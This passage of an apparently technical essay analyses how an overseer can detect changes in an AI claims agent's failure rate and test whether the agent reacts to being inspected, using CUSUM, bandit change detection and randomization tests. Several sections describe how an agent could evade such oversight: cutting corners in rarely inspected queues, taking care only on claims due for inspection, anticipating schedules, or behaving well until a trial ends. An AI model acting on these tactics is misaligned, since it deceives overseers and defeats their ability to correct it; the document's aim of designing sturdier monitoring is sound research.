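The standard method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which dates from the 1950s. As Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, it keeps a running score. Each observation $x_n$ adds its log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much likelier the observation is after the change than before it:

$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}\right).$$

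Here $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the distributions before and after the change, and the alarm sounds when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$.

Suppose the overseer of the insurance claims is watching for a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4%. Each failure adds $\ln(0.04/0.02)$, or 0.693, to the score, and each sound claim subtracts 0.0206. While the rate is still 2%, failures come about 50 claims apart, and 34 sound claims cancel one failure, so the score keeps falling back to zero. At 4%, failures come about 25 claims apart, and the 24 sound claims between them subtract only 0.49, so the score climbs by about 0.2 per failure.

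The floor at zero prevents an agent from building up credit through good work and drawing on it later. Without the floor, a hundred good weeks would push the score down to about −317, and after the rate doubled, the score would take 40,000 inspections, or 80 weeks, to return to zero. SAO's averages have the same weakness.

A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. With $b = 5.5$, a standard approximation gives one false alarm in about 95 weeks and an average delay of about 600 inspections, or a little over a week, after the rate doubles. Sounding the alarm at fifteen failures a week is simpler and about as fast, but it raises about four false alarms a year.

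### When the new rate is unknown

To use CUSUM, the overseer must specify the new rate in advance. A score built to detect a rise to 4% goes up on average only if the true rate is above 2.9%, so a lasting rise to 2.8% would trigger an alarm only by chance. The same score would not detect a fall to 1%, although an improvement can be the first sign that an agent has started taking special care with inspected work.

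The generalised likelihood ratio, or GLR, avoids the guess. After each observation, the overseer considers every possible starting point for the change and, for each one, the new rate that best fits the data since then. Kartzman, Hawkins and Hale (2026), in *Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection*, give the formula for yes-or-no results:

$$\mathrm{GLR}_n = \max_{0 \le k < n}\; (n-k)\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\hat p_{k+1:n},\, p_0\right),$$

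where $p_0$ is the old failure rate and $\hat p_{k+1:n}$ is the share of failures since observation $k$. Twenty failures among the latest 500 claims would bring it to at least 3.97.

An overseer may not know the old rate either. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) uses a version of the test that splits the record at every possible point and compares the average on each side with the overall average. This version needs many more inspections. Suppose the overseer has ten weeks of inspections at 2% when the rate doubles, and accepts a 1% chance that the test will ever raise a false alarm. With the threshold that Besson and colleagues recommend in practice, and ignoring noise, the alarm comes after about 5,700 more inspections, or eleven weeks. With a hundred weeks of records it comes after about 2,800, because the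 overseer knows the old rate more precisely. Part of the gap between these figures and CUSUM's 600 comes from the stricter false-alarm limit, which covers all future weeks together.

### The shortest possible delay

Even an overseer who knows both rates can't speed up detection indefinitely. Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama (2021), in *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection*, study an overseer who chooses what to observe in each round and sees only the result of that choice. Let $\alpha$ be the highest tolerated probability of a false alarm within a set period. For small $\alpha$ and a long period, they prove that the average delay is at least about

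$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\max_a \mathrm{KL}\!\left(f_1^{a},\, f_0^{a}\right)},$$

where $f_0^a$ and $f_1^a$ are the distributions of results from action $a$ before and after the change. The action with the largest divergence is the "most informative action", and an overseer who knew which one it was would choose it every time.

The proof treats the alarm as evidence of a change. If the alarm has a probability of at most $\alpha$ without a change and at least one half with one, it provides evidence of order $\ln(1/\alpha)$. The overseer computes the alarm from the observations, so it can't contain more evidence than they do. Each observation contributes at most the maximum divergence on average, so the delay is at least of order $\ln(1/\alpha)$ divided by the maximum divergence.

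For a rise from 2% to 4%, the divergence is about 0.0079 per inspected claim. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the overseer needs about 580 inspections. At an inspection rate of 5%, the agent handles about 11,600 claims in that time, with some 230 more failures than at the old rate. The same formula gives these figures for other changes:

| Change in failure rate | Divergence per inspection | Inspections needed | Claims handled at 5% inspection |
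|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 8% | 0.053 | 87 | 1,740 |
| 2% to 4% | 0.0079 | 580 | 11,600 |
| 2% to 1% | 0.0031 | 1,480 | 29,600 |
| 2% to 3% | 0.0022 | 2,080 | 41,600 |

Detecting a rise half as large takes between three and four times as many inspections. Inspecting 10% of claims instead of 5% would halve the figures in the last column but would not change the number of inspections needed.

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, because the formula is exact only in the limit. For a fixed $\alpha$, the bound that Gopalan and colleagues prove is a twentieth as large, or 29 inspections for the doubled rate. The guarantee for their detection algorithm is $8/(1-\varepsilon)$ times the formula, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of rounds spent on random exploration. That is about 5,200 inspections when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The formula also omits the length of the period that $\alpha$ covers.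 A CUSUM needs about 600 inspections if the chance of a false alarm is 1% per week, but about 890 if it is 1% per ten weeks.

SAO missed a rise in the household failure rate from 0.2 to 0.3. That rise has a divergence of 0.028, so by this formula it takes about 160 inspections to detect. SAO made over 600 household inspections after the change, so a test designed to find changes could have detected it.

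Some signals provide much more evidence per observation. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses CUSUM to detect when a language model starts to make things up. The researchers estimate that their signal, which combines 33 measurements per token (a word or part of a word), provides about 3.5 nats of evidence per token. Nats measure evidence on a natural logarithmic scale, so 4.6 nats correspond to odds of 100 to 1. One or two tokens would provide as much evidence as 580 inspected claims.

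### Choosing where to look

Targeting inspections well can reduce the number needed by more than using a better test. Suppose the overall failure rate doubled because the agent now fails on 31% of complicated claims instead of 11%. If the overseer inspects only complicated claims, each inspection provides 0.146 nats, and the formula gives 32 inspections instead of 580. But if the rate doubled because the share of complicated claims tripled, the agent would still fail on 11% of them, and an overseer who inspected only those claims would not see the change.

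The most informative action depends on what changed, which the overseer doesn't know. Gopalan and colleagues' algorithm chooses an action at random in a fixed share of rounds and otherwise takes the action that would be most informative if its current best guess about the change were right. Kartzman and colleagues object that a fixed share delays detection, so they explore in a smaller share of rounds the longer ago the suspected change happened. With two queues and a suspected change 1,000 rounds ago, their rule explores in 20% of rounds.

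*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes a simpler rule for an overseer who knows both rates but can watch only one queue at a time. The overseer runs CUSUM on one queue and moves to the next whenever the score falls to zero. This rule is exactly optimal under certain assumptions about when changes occur.

An overseer can also vary how much it inspects. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* (2011) adds a second, lower threshold, below which the overseer skips observations. In simulations, this needed far fewer observations before the change than skipping at random, which is effectively what an overseer does when it inspects at a fixed 5% rate.

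All these methods save effort by inspecting less where things seem fine. The analysis behind them assumes that changes aren't targeted at the places the overseer has stopped inspecting.

### Missing the moment

Auer and Chiang drop that assumption and prove what can happen when an adversary knows the player's algorithm, but not its random choices, and places a change where the player is least likely to notice it.

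The game has two arms. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/8 and otherwise nothing, so each play of arm 2 earns 1/8 less on average than a play of arm 1. If a player's regret on these rewards over $T$ rounds is at most $C(\log T)^\beta$, the player plays arm 2 at most $8C(\log T)^\beta$ times on average.

The adversary divides the game into phases. The first lasts $T^{\kappa}$ rounds, where $\kappa$ is any constant below 1, and each later phase is three times as long as the one before. The number of phases grows in proportion to $\log T$, so in at least one phase the player's expected number of plays of arm 2 is only of order $(\log T)^{\beta-1}$. At the start of that phase, the adversary permanently raises arm 2's chance of a reward from 3/8 to 5/8, making it the better arm.

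The change is large, so a player who plays arm 2 often would soon detect it. Each play of arm 2 provides $\tfrac14\ln\tfrac53$, or about 0.128 nats, of evidence on average, so reaching evidence of 100 to 1 takes about 36 plays. A player who tries arm 2 only five times in the whole phase collects 0.64 nats on average, which is evidence of less than 2 to 1. The probability of missing the change falls exponentially with the number of plays. When $\beta$ is below 2, the number of plays grows more slowly than $\log T$, so this probability falls more slowly than any power of $T$.

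The phases grow longer so that the player's earlier gains can't make up for the loss. Suppose they last 1,000, 3,000, 9,000 and 27,000 rounds, and the change comes at the start of the fourth. Over the first 13,000 rounds, a player on arm 1 earns 1,625 more than arm 2 would have given. If the player then misses the change for the whole fourth phase, it loses 3,375. Even if it switches to arm 2 immediately afterwards, its regret is 1,750.

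The theorem states that, for any $\kappa < 1$ and any $\eta > 0$, once $T$ is large enough, the player's regret is at least

$$\frac{T^{\kappa}}{8} - 4\sqrt{T\log T} \quad\text{with probability at least}\quad \frac{1}{16\,T^{\eta}} - \frac{2}{T^2}.$$

When $\kappa$ is close to 1, the loss is almost proportional to the length of the game. The theorem covers every $\beta$ below 2, so a player who wants a reliable guarantee against adversaries has to accept stochastic regret of order $(\log T)^2$. SAO's repeated pulls of the weaker arm are therefore largely unavoidable.

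### An adversary that backs off

In the example, a player that notices the change promptly collects arm 1's rewards for 13,000 rounds and arm 2's higher rewards from then on, and finishes with 1,625 more than either arm alone would have earned. If it notices in 90% of runs and misses the fourth phase in the other 10%, its average regret is about −1,290.

Auer and Chiang's second adversary limits the gains that would otherwise offset the losses in average regret. It raises arm 2's chance of a reward at the same moment as before, but counts how often the player tries that arm. Once the count for the phase passes a limit, set at four times the bound on the expected number of plays, the adversary lowers the chance to 3/8 again for the rest of the game. If the limit is 40 plays, a player who tries arm 2 often enough to risk discovering the improvement gains about 5 from it instead of 1,625. A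 player who rarely tries arm 2 still has regret of 1,750, because the arm stays good. With the same 10% chance of missing the change, average regret is now about +170. In general, expected regret is at least $T^{\kappa-\eta}/128 - 3\sqrt{T\log T}$.

This adversary needs to know only how often the player has looked, not what the player believes. An AI agent that could tell which claims were inspected could follow the same rule. It could handle a rarely inspected queue carelessly until inspections there became frequent, then return to its old standard. The overseer would have a few odd results from the start of the more frequent inspections, followed by a long run of normal ones.

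### Forced exploration

Bandit algorithms for changing rewards usually protect against missed changes with forced exploration, playing every arm on a schedule regardless of past results. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, explain that ordinary plays aren't enough because a good algorithm for stochastic rewards plays a weak arm only about $\log T$ times in $T$ rounds. A good detector needs about $\log T$ observations after a change, so collecting them could take all $T$ rounds.

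Besson and colleagues' algorithm, GLR-klUCB, has three parts. klUCB, a bandit algorithm that works well for yes-or-no rewards, chooses the arm in most rounds. The GLR test monitors each arm's results, and forced exploration ensures that the test gets data from every arm. When the test signals a change, the main version of the algorithm discards all its records and starts learning again.

The schedule balances two losses. If the player spends a share $\varepsilon$ of its rounds on forced visits, those visits cause regret of order $\varepsilon T$. Each of the $A$ arms gets a forced visit about once every $A/\varepsilon$ rounds, so $N$ changes cause regret of order $N(A/\varepsilon)\log T$ before the test catches them. The two are equal when $\varepsilon$ is of order $\sqrt{NA\log T/T}$. The player doesn't know $N$ in advance, so GLR-klUCB replaces it with $k$, which starts at 1 and goes up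 by one with every alarm:

$$\varepsilon_k = c\,\sqrt{\frac{kA\ln T}{T}}.$$

With two queues, 10,000 rounds and $c = 1$, forced visits take up 4.3% of rounds at first, and each queue gets one about every 46 rounds. At that pace, the 160 inspections needed to detect a rise in the household failure rate from 0.2 to 0.3 would take about 7,500 rounds.

Forced exploration also raises regret on problems that would otherwise be easy. Besson and colleagues cite a theorem by Garivier and Moulines showing that if an algorithm's regret over $T$ rounds is $R$ on a problem where nothing changes, there is a similar problem with at most two changes where its regret is at least of order $T/R$. An algorithm with logarithmic regret when nothing changes therefore has nearly linear regret on some problem with changes. An overseer who insists on catching changes has to keep inspecting queues that have looked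 unrewarding for years.

The guarantees for these algorithms hold only if changes are large enough and far enough apart. For GLR-klUCB, the required spacing grows with the inverse square of the size of the change. If the failure rate in one of two queues falls from 50% to 10% in a game of a million rounds, the guarantee requires about 520,000 rounds between changes, with $c = 1$ and the practical threshold. A rise from 2% to 4% is a twentieth as large, so it would require about four hundred times that spacing, which is far longer than the game.

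Huang and colleagues generalise the design to combine almost any good bandit algorithm with any good detector, but changes of a given minimum size must still be spaced on the order of $\sqrt{T\log T}$ rounds apart. Their simulations also include cases the theory doesn't cover. In games of 100,000 rounds with changes of between 0.1 and 0.4, the best combination caught an average of 8.5 out of 9.6 changes when they came about 10,200 rounds apart, but no combination caught more than 6% when they came 32 rounds apart. After a miss, the detectors usually recovered within a few changes unless the changes came very close together.

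In the same simulations, forced exploration made little difference. Over ten million rounds, the algorithm caught an average of 121.8 out of 126.2 changes with forced exploration and 120.9 without it. Regret was 7% lower with forced exploration, but that is well within the variation between runs. However, the simulated changes came at random times, regardless of what the player was doing. They therefore seldom tested the strategy of Auer and Chiang's adversary, which waits for a phase in which the player hardly looks.

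Forced exploration is unnecessary if every change is visible wherever the player is looking. Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021), in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, show this for changes that affect all arms together, as when a factory fault alters the readings of many sensors at once. A model update that makes an agent worse at every kind of claim would be similar, but an agent cutting corners only in the neglected queue would not be.

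In *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to nine kinds of bandit problem. In some of these, the player sees only the sum of several results, so two changes can cancel out. They therefore choose the forced visits so that any change in the rewards shifts at least one monitored average. An overseer who tracks only the overall failure rate can similarly miss a change if car claims get better while household claims get worse.

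They also test a version that uses some of its forced visits on the options whose results show the most evidence of change, rather than visiting the options in a fixed order. Every option still gets at least one visit in each block. In games of a million rounds, this cut the average delay from 7,482 rounds to 3,288 and raised the number of changes caught from 13.1 to 13.9 out of 15.7.

### Gradual drift

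These methods assume sudden changes, so they don't fit gradual drift. Suppose the claims agent's failure rate rises by 0.02 percentage points a week, doubling from 2% to 4% in a hundred weeks. Some detectors compare the older half of a recent window of results with the newer half. In an eight-week window, the drift would make the halves differ by an average of 0.08 points, while chance alone typically makes them differ by about 0.44. Such a detector could miss the entire rise. A test that compares the latest results with the original 2%, or with the whole record, would eventually detect the rise because the small weekly increases add up.

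Gerogiannis and colleagues tested their method on rewards that drift in small random steps. They compared it with WeightUCB, an algorithm that gradually discounts old observations, and gave WeightUCB the true amount of drift. When the steps were very small, WeightUCB's regret was 7.3 times theirs in one type of problem and 3.4 times theirs in another. With larger steps, WeightUCB did better in two of the three types of problem. They suggest that slow drift looks much like no drift over the recent past, so the detector can wait until the total shift is large enough to justify a restart. When drift is fast, the player's estimates go out of date before the detector has enough evidence. They offer this as an explanation of the experiments but do not prove it, since their guarantee covers only sudden changes with quiet periods in between.

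Restarting can also hide gradual drift from an overseer. After an alarm, these algorithms clear their records and treat the current level as normal. This suits a bandit player who only wants the best arm now. But if the claims agent's failure rate rises gradually and triggers an alarm at 3%, the restarted test will measure departures from 3%, and the next alarm may not come until the rate is well above 4%. An overseer who wants to know how far the agent has moved from its original standard has to keep the original record and continue testing against it.

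## Can an overseer test whether a system reacts to being overseen?

A change detector can show that an agent's failure rate changed, but not whether the overseer's actions caused the change. DeepMind, an AI laboratory, made an early attempt to pose this second problem to learning agents in a small game called "friend or foe".

### Three rooms

The game is one of several in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) built to isolate safety problems in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The agent starts each episode in a room with two boxes, one of which holds a reward. In the white room, chance decides which. In the green room, a friend guesses the agent's next choice from its past choices and puts the reward in that box. In the red room, a foe also guesses, but puts the reward in the box the agent seems least likely to choose. Friend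 and foe both use a smoothed form of "fictitious play", which tracks how often the agent has chosen each box, gives more weight to recent choices, and assumes the pattern will continue.

In the white room, the agent should learn which box gives more reward. In the green room, it should pick either box and stick with it, so that the friend can predict its choice. In the red room, it should choose at random, because the foe can exploit any habit.

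Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, separately in each room for a million steps. Both did well with the friend in most runs. A2C learned to randomise and came close to the best possible score in all three rooms. Rainbow makes the same choice every time except for occasional random exploratory moves. In the red room, it worked around this by walking into a wall until an exploratory move sent it left or right. This worked quite well until the training schedule cut exploratory moves to about 1%, which made its behaviour almost predictable again.

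These older results come from small networks and are weak evidence about current systems. The experiments also measured how well the agents coped, not whether they could tell a friend from a foe. Each agent trained in one room at a time and had no memory of earlier episodes, so A2C could learn to randomise against the foe without identifying it as a foe.

### Hostility as a reaction

Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, proposed a definition that makes detection possible in principle. In their model, a player faces an environment. Here the player is the overseer and the environment is the AI system under inspection. The player's private strategy is the set of probabilities with which it is about to choose its actions. An environment is friendly if it reacts to that strategy in a way that raises the player's payoff, adversarial if its reaction lowers the payoff, and indifferent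 if it does not react.

Let $U(x,z)$ be the player's payoff when the player chooses $x$ and the environment chooses $z$. Each side has a default strategy $Q$ and may move to another strategy $P$, at a cost that grows with the KL divergence between the two:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[U(X,Z)] - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{KL}(P_X, Q_X) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(P_Z, Q_Z).$$

The player tries to make $J$ as large as possible. The environment does the same if $\beta$ is positive, and tries to make $J$ as small as possible if $\beta$ is negative. The size of $\beta$ determines how far the environment can afford to stray from its default, and $\alpha$ does the same for the player. If the player's strategy is fixed, the environment's best response is

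$$P(z) = \frac{Q(z)\,e^{\beta U(z)}}{\sum_{z'} Q(z')\,e^{\beta U(z')}}, \qquad U(z) = \sum_x P(x)\,U(x,z).$$

When $\beta$ is positive, the environment is more likely to make choices that suit the player, and when $\beta$ is negative, it is less likely to. At $\beta = 0$, the environment keeps its default probabilities.

Ortega and Legg illustrate this with a two-armed bandit that hides one reward behind one of its arms in every round. By default, the reward is behind arm 1 with probability 0.4 and behind arm 2 with probability 0.6. They compare two ways of playing 1,000 rounds. One player tosses a fair coin in every round. The other plays each arm 500 times by a fixed rule, for example all of arm 1 first and then all of arm 2. Both use each arm about equally often, but only the second is predictable. Their formula gives these average rewards:

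| $\beta$ | Coin tosses | Predictable, on arm 1 | Predictable, on arm 2 | Predictable, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (indifferent) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 (friendly) | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| −1 (adversarial) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| −2 (very adversarial) | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For example, when $\beta = -1$ and the player is certain to choose arm 1, the reward is behind that arm with probability $0.4e^{-1}/(0.4e^{-1}+0.6)$, or about 0.20.

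Choosing arms by coin toss earns 0.5 on average for every $\beta$. Both hiding places are then worth the same to the player, so the exponentials cancel and the environment stays at its default. The coin protects the player from a foe, but it also keeps the player from detecting one, because arm 1 pays 40% of the time and arm 2 pays 60% for all four bandits. To find out which bandit it faces, the player has to vary how predictable its choices are. Against the bandit with $\beta = -1$, arm 1 pays 40% of the time during coin tossing and 20% during a long run of arm 1. A player who knew both rates would need about 49 rounds of the run to collect 100-to-1 evidence for the lower rate.

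The general version of this comparison uses mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the environment has no access to the player's strategy, then once the chosen arm is known, the strategy reveals nothing more about where the reward was. Mutual information above zero means that information about the private strategy has somehow reached the environment. *Reactive bandits with attitude* (Ortega, Kim and Lee, 2015) had already shown how a player can learn to play well against reactive bandits from the rewards it observes.

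But the 2018 model describes a single round. Ortega and Legg acknowledge that learning an environment's attitude from many rounds requires further assumptions, such as that the environment stays the same. Drift violates this assumption. Suppose an indifferent bandit's default for arm 1 falls from 40% to 20% just as the player begins its run on that arm. The rewards would look exactly like those of the bandit with $\beta = -1$.

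### A private coin

The overseer can guard against such coincidences by choosing at random when to change its behaviour. Suppose it tosses a coin each week to choose between heavy and light inspection and tells nobody the result. If the agent's later outcomes were fixed in advance, the coin cannot affect them. The failure rate may climb, jump or follow the seasons, but it can match the coin tosses only by chance, and the overseer can calculate the probability of such a match.

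The alternative is an adaptive adversary. *Chasing Ghosts* (2014) describes a version called a "reactive adversary", which fixes a rule for each round before the game begins. Each rule turns the player's choices in that round and the previous $\ell$ rounds into a reward. The rules may vary from round to round, so a system modeled this way can drift and react at the same time. A useful test must detect the reaction even when the system is also drifting.

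*Time series experiments and causal estimands* (Bojinov and Shephard, 2017) describes a test with this property for a single system followed over time. Each week's outcome could depend on every inspection decision so far. With two levels of inspection, there are two possible outcomes for the first week, four for the second and eight for the third, or fourteen in all, of which the overseer sees only three.

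The null hypothesis of the test, the claim that it tries to refute, fills in the other eleven. It states that the inspection level makes no difference to any outcome in any week, so each week's outcome would have been the same under every other sequence of inspections. The overseer then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a statistic that measures how strongly outcomes go together with the inspection level, and calculate it for the actual coin tosses.
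2. Toss the coins again on paper, keep the outcomes as they were, and recalculate the statistic. Do this for every possible sequence of tosses, or for a large random selection.
3. Calculate the p-value, which is the share of sequences that give a result at least as extreme as the actual one.

If the null hypothesis is true, the actual tosses are a random draw from the same set, so a p-value of 5% or less occurs at most 5% of the time. This holds for any number of weeks and any pattern in the outcomes because the calculation treats only the coin tosses as random. Bojinov and Shephard developed the method partly for a hedge fund that had randomly assigned trades to people or algorithms.

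Inspections pose a problem that trades do not, because an overseer who checks more claims in a week finds more failures that week even if the agent never reacts. The overseer can avoid this by varying the amount of inspection in one week and measuring outcomes the next, using the same measurement procedure every time.

### Ten coin tosses

A switchback experiment moves a whole system, such as a ride-hailing market, back and forth between two treatments over successive blocks of time. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) describes a test for carryover, which is the effect of one block's treatment on later outcomes. Liu and Zhong divide the experiment into sections and pair them. In each pair, they redraw the treatment for the last block of the first section, keep all other treatments the same, and measure outcomes in the second section.

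A simple version of the test for the insurance claims takes twenty weeks, split into ten pairs. In the first week of each pair, the overseer tosses a coin and inspects 20% of claims on heads or 5% on tails. In the second week, the overseer always inspects a random 5% (500 claims) and counts the failures. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
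| First week's inspection | light | heavy | heavy | light | heavy | light | light | heavy | light | heavy |
| Failures in second week | 12 | 8 | 9 | 15 | 10 | 16 | 18 | 11 | 17 | 14 |

Failures become more common over the twenty weeks regardless of the coin flips. They are also less common after heavy inspection, averaging 10.4 compared with 15.6 after light inspection. To get a statistic, the overseer can subtract the overall average of 13 from each of the five counts that follow heavy weeks and add up the results, which gives −13.

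Under the null hypothesis, the ten counts would have been the same however the coins fell. There are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, equally likely sequences of tosses. One sequence, in which the heavy weeks come before exactly the five lowest counts, gives the most extreme statistic, −15. Two sequences give −14, and three give −13, including the actual one. Six of the 1,024 sequences are at least as extreme as the actual one, so the p-value is about 0.6%. This assumes the overseer decided beforehand to look for fewer failures after heavy inspection. If a change in either direction would have counted, the six sequences with every toss reversed count too, and the p-value is 1.2%.

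The rising trend doesn't invalidate this result, because it appears in all 1,024 comparisons. It makes the counts more variable and the test less sensitive, but it cannot raise the false alarm rate. The overseer has to choose the statistic and the schedule in advance. If the overseer tried several statistics and reported the best one, the false alarm rate would no longer be guaranteed.

### What ten tosses can miss

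The guarantee against false alarms holds even for a very short experiment, but such an experiment may be unable to detect a reaction. With four pairs there are sixteen possible sequences, so the p-value cannot fall below 6.25%. Liu and Zhong point out that a test at the 5% level needs at least five random assignments, and five are enough only if the results line up almost perfectly.

A test with ten pairs will detect a large reaction but often miss a modest one. Suppose heavy inspection lowers the following week's failure rate from 4% to 2%. By a rough normal approximation, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect this about nine times in ten. It would detect a fall from 3% to 2% about half the time, and a fall from 2.5% to 2% about a quarter of the time. These estimates include only the chance variation from sampling 500 claims, and any other variation between weeks would make detection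 less likely.

A larger dataset does not necessarily contain more random assignments. Liu and Zhong give an example from a simulated ride-hailing experiment with 300,000 requests in 300 blocks. The example uses a related test, which compares long stretches of one treatment with long stretches of the other and needs at least five usable stretches. If the analyst assumes that effects can persist for 5,000 requests, the expected number of usable stretches is below two, and there is a 98% chance of getting fewer than five. Similarly, a year of detailed oversight logs with three changes of inspection policy contains at most three random assignments, and none if managers chose the dates.

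The carryover test can also show how long an effect lasts. The horizon is the number of days for which an inspection may affect outcomes. To test a horizon of two days, the overseer leaves out the first two days of every measured week and checks whether the rest still depends on the coin. If effects never last beyond two days, they never last beyond three either, so Liu and Zhong test the shortest horizon first and stop at the first one they cannot reject. This keeps the chance of rejecting any true horizon below 5%. If the test rejects horizons of zero and one day but not two, the overseer can conclude that the effect lasts longer than a day, but not that it ends after two.

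In Liu and Zhong's simulations, the test was best at finding effects that began just beyond the tested horizon, and worse at finding delayed ones. Effects can also cancel out, since an agent that was careful for two days after a heavy week and careless for the next two might leave the weekly count unchanged.

The test also depends on secrecy, because it assumes that future inspections do not affect present outcomes. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) argues that this assumption is guaranteed to hold when the experimenter controls the treatments and the subject can't know the next one. A passenger, for instance, does not know what the fare will be in an hour, but an AI agent with access to the office calendar might know which weeks will bring heavy inspection. The overseer can reduce this risk by tossing the coin just before each week begins.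 Liu and Zhong also offer a test for anticipation, which redraws only future treatments and checks whether present outcomes are correlated with them. A positive result would suggest that the schedule had leaked.

### Reaction without hostility

A low p-value in the claims example would show that heavy inspection reduced failures in the following week. The most ordinary explanation is that inspectors who check four times as many claims send the agent more corrections, and the agent learns from them, as intended.

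The reaction may come from outside the agent. Staff who know an inspection is under way might pass the agent simpler claims for a while, and customers who hear about it might fill in their forms more carefully. In a ride-hailing market, an earlier price affects later trips by changing where the drivers are, even if nobody is resisting the experiment.

Ortega and Legg's $\beta$ describes how an agent's reaction affects the overseer's score, not why the agent reacts. Its sign therefore depends on how the overseer defines the payoff. Suppose an agent handles claims more carefully in a queue where it expects inspectors. If the payoff is the number of failures found, the extra care lowers it, and $\beta$ is negative. If the payoff is the number of inspected claims handled correctly, the same behaviour raises it, and $\beta$ is positive.

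A recent experiment shows that it can be hard to infer a motive from a reaction. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave 420 teams of three AI agents coding tasks that could not be solved honestly and told the agents not to discuss the tasks. They also told half of the teams that a human auditor would review their chat. The researchers predicted that this notice would reduce the forbidden discussion, but the discussion doubled. Because the notice was assigned at random, the difference is evidence that the agents reacted to it. But an agent trying to hide its conduct from an auditor would have had a reason to write less in the chat.

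An overseer can narrow down the explanations by ruling out innocent ways that inspection could affect outcomes. The simplest method is to inspect silently during the experiment, so that the agent receives no corrections and neither it nor the people around it know which weeks have heavy inspection. If outcomes still vary with the coin flips, information about the inspections must be reaching the agent or its surroundings by some other route. Finding that route is useful whatever the agent's motive.

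An office can't always stay silent, since it may have to correct the errors it finds. Harris and Miller (2023), in *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series*, solve a similar problem from animal experiments. Their simulated subject chooses left or right while a stimulus appears on one side, and the side of the stimulus affects the chance of a reward. The researchers want to know whether the subject can see the stimulus, but even a subject that sees only the rewards will behave in ways that depend on past stimuli. Inspections correspond to the stimuli, and the office's corrections correspond to the rewards.

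Harris and Miller redraw the stimuli to be consistent with the actual choices and rewards. For example, if the stimulus is on the left 80% of the time and the subject chose left, then in their set-up the stimulus was on the left with probability 0.94 if the subject was rewarded and 0.5 if it was not. The redrawn stimuli follow these probabilities, so learning from rewards no longer looks like seeing the stimulus.

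The method was tested on 1,000 simulated subjects that could not see the stimulus, by checking whether each stimulus was associated with the subject's next choice. At the 5% level, it wrongly concluded that 40 of them could see the stimulus. A simpler method, which redrew each stimulus using only earlier events, made this mistake for 303 subjects.

The method works only if the comments don't fully reveal which claims were inspected. If every inspected claim gets a comment and no other claim does, every redraw reproduces the original inspection schedule, and there is nothing to compare. An overseer could prevent this by randomly withholding some comments and adding others from routine sources, such as customer complaints.

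A similar problem can arise if the overseer inspects more heavily after bad weeks, because inspections and failures then go together even when the agent ignores both. Shuffling the order of the inspection weeks would then give misleading results, because the overseer's rule could never have produced most of the shuffled schedules. The overseer can avoid this problem by choosing inspection weeks with coin tosses that no finding can override.

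### Manipulation without a detectable reaction

An agent may still be manipulating its overseer even if the test fails to reject the null hypothesis. The experiment may have been too small, or the agent may react only after a longer delay than the overseer tested. An agent that planned in advance to earn trust by behaving flawlessly for six months would also pass.

The carryover test also misses an agent that recognises which claims are due for inspection and takes care only over those. The overseer's sample of 500 claims would look excellent after weeks of both heavy and light inspection. The test would find no carryover because last week's inspections don't affect this week's work.

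A manipulative agent can also wait for the test to end. Lyu and Xu (2026), in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, study a player who tries out a strategy in practice games against an opponent that learns from the same record. The player eventually stops practising and either uses the strategy in the next game or gives up on it. An overseer faces the same kind of decision when choosing whether to stop inspecting an agent after a trial.

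An agent that always works well and one that works well only until the trial ends produce the same outcomes during the trial, so no analysis of those outcomes can tell them apart. Another round of inspection would expose the second agent if it had already changed, but the agent could also keep working well through that round. If the overseer's rule for ending the trial depends only on the shared record, the agent can work out when the trial ends. Lyu and Xu prove that no such rule can both rarely accept a strategy that has gone bad and reliably accept a good one.

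Private randomness helps here too. In their procedure, the player accumulates evidence that the strategy is good enough and stops when the evidence reaches a secret threshold drawn at the start. Each game can add only a little evidence, so an opponent who does not know the threshold is unlikely to pick the right moment to change.

This protection makes the trial much longer. If the overseer tolerates a probability $\varepsilon$ of accepting a bad agent, requires a success rate of $q$, and the agent starts at $q+\Delta$, the number of trial rounds is of order

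$$\frac{q(1-q)}{\varepsilon\,\Delta^2}, \quad\text{instead of}\quad \frac{q(1-q)\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\Delta^2} \text{ if the overseer only has to guard against agents that never change.}$$

For a required success rate of 98%, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time and a tolerance of 1%, the trial needs about 19,600 claims instead of about 900, ignoring constant factors. The good agent's advantage also has to last that long. Even then, the guarantee covers only the next claim after the trial. It also assumes that an agent that drops below the standard stays below it for the rest of the trial, so the theorem does not cover an agent that alternates between good and bad spells.

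### Work that the system expects to go unseen

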